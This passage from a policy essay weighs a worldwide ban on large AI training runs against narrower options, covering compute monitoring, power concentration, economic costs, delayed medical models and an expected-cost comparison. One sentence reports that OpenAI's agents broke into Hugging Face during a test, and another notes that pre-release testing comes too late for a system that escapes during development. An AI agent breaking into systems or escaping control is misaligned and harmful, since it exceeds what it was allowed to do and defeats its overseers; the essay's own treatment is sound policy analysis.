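| A home computer | Nearly everyone | None in a free country |

Even in the last case, governments could monitor machines instead of people. They might require chips that shut down during very large calculations unless the owner had a permit. This would be less intrusive than making everyone wear a camera. But people keep their letters, photographs and medical records on the same machines, so a monitor that officials could secretly reprogram would give those officials enormous power.

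The estimates of algorithmic progress given earlier suggest that a system that takes 10²⁷ FLOP to train today could be trained on a home computer in 3 to 12 years, unless a ban slowed the research. A halt of a few years therefore doesn't need mass surveillance, although it might involve searching some researchers' homes. A halt of several decades might need mass surveillance, and a treaty could guard against this by requiring a fresh vote in each country's legislature before home computers could be monitored.

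### Who would hold the power

Under any strict limit, a small group of officials would decide who may train a large model. Mueller warns that people who call for such concentrated power may find it used against them.

The American order that shut down Anthropic's best models in June 2026 makes this worry more concrete. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* notes that in March the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, after the company sought limits on how its models could be used. Anthropic says the Commerce Department's letter three months later gave no specific details of the security concern. The two decisions may be unrelated, but a company that had recently quarrelled with the government could not examine the case against it. A treaty would give officials many more opportunities to issue such orders.

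In *Locked Down*, Leicht expects governments to take control of frontier AI whatever anyone proposes, because states have always taken over technologies that threatened their monopoly on force. Leicht fears that the control will end up with intelligence agencies or capricious political appointees, so the useful task is to design security measures that also distribute some of the power.

Scher and colleagues reply that an unchecked race would concentrate power even more, in the hands of whoever controlled the first superintelligence. The argument is strong if superintelligence is possible soon, but if it is a myth, as Mueller argues, the treaty would concentrate power without any benefit.

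Leaving companies alone doesn't spread power widely either, since five of them own most of the world's AI chips. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Karpf notes that Anthropic called for a slowdown while it was ahead of its competitors, preparing to sell shares and advertising a potential market of $30 trillion.

Sastry and colleagues suggest several safeguards for any system that controls computing power. Governments should exempt small-scale AI computing and all non-AI computing, and use the controls only for dangers so serious that they must act before any harm occurs. They should also choose inspection methods that protect privacy, regularly review which chips the rules cover, and give companies a fair procedure, including a way to appeal. The June order would not have met the requirement for a fair procedure, because the government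 published neither the order nor its evidence.

The exemption for small computers would protect the most people, but it can last only as long as small computers can't train anything dangerous. The vetoes in the draft treaty would let the United States and China restrain each other, but they wouldn't help if both governments wanted the same thing, such as keeping other countries or their own start-ups from catching up.

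### What a halt would do to the economy

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and the other companies building data centres will spend around $800 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027, according to Capital Economics, a research firm cited in CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular* (2026). Stopping this boom would probably not ruin the American economy, because most of the money pays for equipment from abroad, which adds to other countries' output.

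Jason Furman, formerly President Obama's chief economist, estimated in November 2026 that about 75% of data-centre investment goes on imports and that the boom adds 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points to American growth (IBTimes UK, *Economists Warn of Permanent AI Layoffs and Weigh Donald Trump's Stimulus Options*). Other estimates are lower. Capital Economics puts AI investment's contribution at roughly 0.3 points in both 2025 and 2026, and Goldman Sachs economists called the 2025 effect "basically zero" (The Spokesman-Review, *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington*, 2026).

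In a rough worst case, if all $800 billion disappeared and a quarter of it had been paying for American goods and work, the direct loss would be $200 billion, or about 0.6% of a $31 trillion economy. A freeze on new training would do less direct damage because companies would still buy chips to run their existing models.

Falling share prices could do as much harm. Furman and fellow economists Paul Krugman and Jared Bernstein agreed that a bust would affect Americans mainly through the stock market. The S&P 500 has almost doubled in three years, and a treaty that banned better models would undercut the hopes behind much of that rise. A common rule of thumb is that households spend two or three cents less each year for every dollar of stock wealth they lose, so a $10 trillion fall would cut spending by $200 billion to $300 billion a year. Furman added that stock market crashes alone rarely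 cause recessions.

Some of this loss may happen even without a treaty. In the conversation, which Krugman published as *Bubbel Trubbel* (2026), Bernstein called the boom "probably a bubble". He put the industry's revenue at just under $300 billion and thought it would need revenue of $2 trillion to $3 trillion to justify the investment. If Bernstein is right, a treaty would partly bring forward a crash that was already coming, but governments would be blamed for it.

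Krugman expects Taiwan and South Korea to suffer most from a fall in spending. Since a treaty would depend on inspecting their chip and memory factories, both would probably want compensation.

Stopping people from using current models would cost more than freezing new training. Customers pay the industry nearly $300 billion a year and presumably value the services at more than that. Companies that had reorganised their work around AI would have to hire and train people to do what the AI had done. The draft treaty avoids most of this cost by leaving existing models in use. But if inspectors also had to stop people from using those models for AI research, a freeze on training would start to take away existing services.

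The cost of a freeze also grows the longer it lasts. If the economy would otherwise grow by 2.5% a year, with better AI models contributing half a percentage point of that, a ten-year freeze would leave it about 5% smaller than it would have been. People who expect superintelligence to transform the economy would estimate a far larger loss, though they would usually also see more danger in continuing.

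### Medical discoveries that would come later

Evo 2, the genome model whose developers left out viruses that infect people, is an example of what medicine might lose. Many people who take a genetic test learn that they have a mutation whose effect nobody knows. In the Arc Institute's tests on variants of BRCA1, a gene linked to breast and ovarian cancer, Evo 2 told harmful mutations from harmless ones with over 90% accuracy. Its largest version has 40 billion weights and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of genetic code. At six operations per weight per letter, the training took about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than twice the draft treaty's limit.

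The treaty's technical body could exempt a model like this, but either the United States or China could object. The objection might be reasonable, because people can train such a model further on dangerous viruses. Patients would have to wait while the two governments argued.

Other scientific models would have been unaffected. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, won its developers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. DeepMind trained it on 128 processor cores for about eleven days. Even at full speed, those cores could have done about 7.5 × 10²¹ FLOP in that time, so the project would have needed no approval. Both models would have been legal under Aguirre's much higher cap.

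Delaying AI may also delay cures less than it seems. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, discuss the argument that clinical trials, rather than drug discovery, hold medicine back. If promising drugs are already waiting for trials, finding more a year sooner helps few patients. Kapoor and colleagues ask whether computer simulations and better regulation could speed up testing. Much of that work could continue under a ban on large training runs.

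### Would narrower rules stop an unsafe AGI built elsewhere?

Critics of a worldwide ban have proposed several less burdensome policies. The ban's supporters judge each by what it would do about a dangerous system in another country.

Mueller would regulate particular uses of AI and leave computing in general free. Health officials might set rules for medical AI, for example, and transport officials for self-driving cars. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) published an analysis arguing that such rules can be just as onerous as rules on models, and often much more so. They also wouldn't do anything about an AGI abroad until someone used it at home. They could even miss one at home, because an AI can do harm before anyone puts it to a regulated use, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face during a test. Mueller would answer that no such AGI exists.

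Kapoor and colleagues favour making society more resilient to attacks and accidents. Software companies could, for example, fix security flaws faster, and hospitals could keep backup systems that work without the internet. Such measures would reduce the damage an AGI could do, wherever it came from, but wouldn't stop anyone from building one. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they think keeping them out of the wrong hands won't be enough.

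Resilience works best if danger grows gradually enough for people to adapt. Kapoor and colleagues have some evidence that it will. When they had frontier AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers, which suggests that AI can't yet do open-ended research by itself. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed is evidence against gradual growth, but METR measured well-specified tasks, which AI does much better than open-ended research.

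In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but proposes a five-part American law to slow the leading companies down. Companies would have to assess the risks before training an advanced model or using it internally. Outside testers would examine the model, and the government could block it if it was unsafe. Evaluators would work inside the companies. A company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor, and would have to meet safety thresholds before going further (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, 2026). Amodei said Anthropic had already delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

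The American government can't apply this law to Chinese companies, but the law might slow them anyway. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that they are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow the Americans. They train on American models' answers, for example, and adopt methods that American companies have already proved. Two waits of 90 days would use up a six-month American lead if Chinese companies kept their present speed, but ChinaTalk's figures suggest they would probably slow down because they would have less to copy. That would delay a Chinese AGI, but it wouldn't prevent a Chinese company from eventually building one by itself.

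US politicians may never consider their country's lead in AI large enough to slow down. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large the lead would have to be, and nobody had a clear answer.

The law might also be weak at home. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports required risk reports but doubts that anyone could word the requirement to prevent a reluctant company from complying only on paper. OpenAI would prefer limits on capability that all developers share. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says that the company paused training of its most capable models in September 2026, which hurt its competitive position, without knowing whether its rivals were being as careful. The paper proposes measuring progress partly by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text.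 Unlike a FLOP limit, a perplexity limit would account for better algorithms, but nobody can measure a model's perplexity until training is under way.

President Trump could veto any such law, and overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. According to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, the new Congress will have at least 250 Democrats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If they all voted for the law, up to 40 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators would have to join them. Wiblin thinks this would be hard at today's level of concern, but that the support of 60 senators, enough to stop opponents from blocking a vote, is probably possible.

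Hassabis's proposed watchdog would come closer to reaching foreign developers. He wants to model it on FINRA, the body American brokers fund to police themselves under government supervision. Axios reports that developers would hand over their models up to 30 days before release to be tested for dangerous abilities, including deception. Under the plan, the watchdog could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the danger grew. If the tests became compulsory, they would influence a foreign company that wanted American customers, but not an army or a secret project. Testing before release would also be too late for a system that escaped during development.

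Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Their companion article in Just Security, *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (2026), presents mutual restraint as the rational choice for the United States and China. If both countries accepted audited limits, these could stop an unsafe project at a declared company in either country. They would do less about hidden projects or projects in third countries unless auditors could also look for undeclared chips, which would require much of the inspection system that a ban needs.

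| Policy | Effect on an unsafe AGI built elsewhere |
|---|---|
| Rules for particular uses | None until someone uses it at home |
| Resilience | Doesn't prevent it, but limits the damage |
| American pacing law | Probably delays it by some months |
| US-led watchdog | Discourages companies that want American customers |
| Audited limits in the US and China | Could stop a declared project in either country |
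| Worldwide ban | Could stop it anywhere, if inspectors find it and states act in time |

Miotti objects in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that merely slowing down would do nothing about the threat of extinction. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a national ban in the United States, and Alex Sobel introduced one in the British Parliament in September 2026. National bans would have the same limited reach as a pacing law, so both plans include working towards an international ban.

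### How the odds change the answer

None of the narrower policies would reliably stop a determined foreign project. Whether that justifies a ban despite its drawbacks depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how suddenly it would arrive.

Suppose a catastrophe would cost 1,000 points. Resilience costs 1 point, a pacing law costs 10 and a worldwide ban costs 40, including the lost liberty. If danger grew gradually, resilience would prevent 50% of catastrophes, the pacing law 70% and the ban 80%. If it arrived suddenly, they would prevent 20%, 30% and 70%. The expected cost of a policy is its own cost plus the remaining chance of catastrophe times 1,000:

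| Chance of catastrophe without new rules | No new rules | Resilience | Pacing law | Worldwide ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, gradual | 10 | **6** | 13 | 42 |
| 1%, sudden | 10 | **9** | 17 | 43 |
| 10%, gradual | 100 | 51 | **40** | 60 |
| 10%, sudden | 100 | 81 | 80 | **70** |

With these numbers, the ban is the best choice once the risk reaches about 8% if catastrophe would be sudden, or 30% if it would be gradual and leave time to react. Amodei's estimate of 10 to 25% falls between these thresholds, so the best choice within it is the ban for a sudden catastrophe and the pacing law for a gradual one. Amodei and Miotti could therefore agree about the size of the risk and still disagree about the policy.

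The ban's advantage in the last row could easily disappear. If the ban prevented only half of sudden catastrophes, because some states cheated or stayed outside, its expected loss would rise from 70 to 90, more than that of either alternative. If enforcing it added one percentage point to the chance of an equally terrible war, its expected loss would rise to 80, the same as for the pacing law. But someone who counts the loss of all future generations might put a catastrophe at 10,000 points instead of 1,000. For that person, the ban would become the best choice against a sudden danger before the risk reached 1%.

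Nobody knows what the ban would actually cost, and some people doubt that the costs would stay so modest. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) argues that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology with the usual dangers, such as inequality. They want governments to make reducing the uncertainty a high priority.

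Governments can also combine policies, and some preparations are useful whichever row of the table is right. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues looked for measures that would cost little or bring clear benefits even if the feared automation of AI research never happened, and ruled out new regulators that someone could easily misuse. They recommend developing technology to check agreements between countries that distrust each other. This would give a government a way to check a ban years sooner if it decided it needed one, at the risk of wasting some research money if it never signed one.
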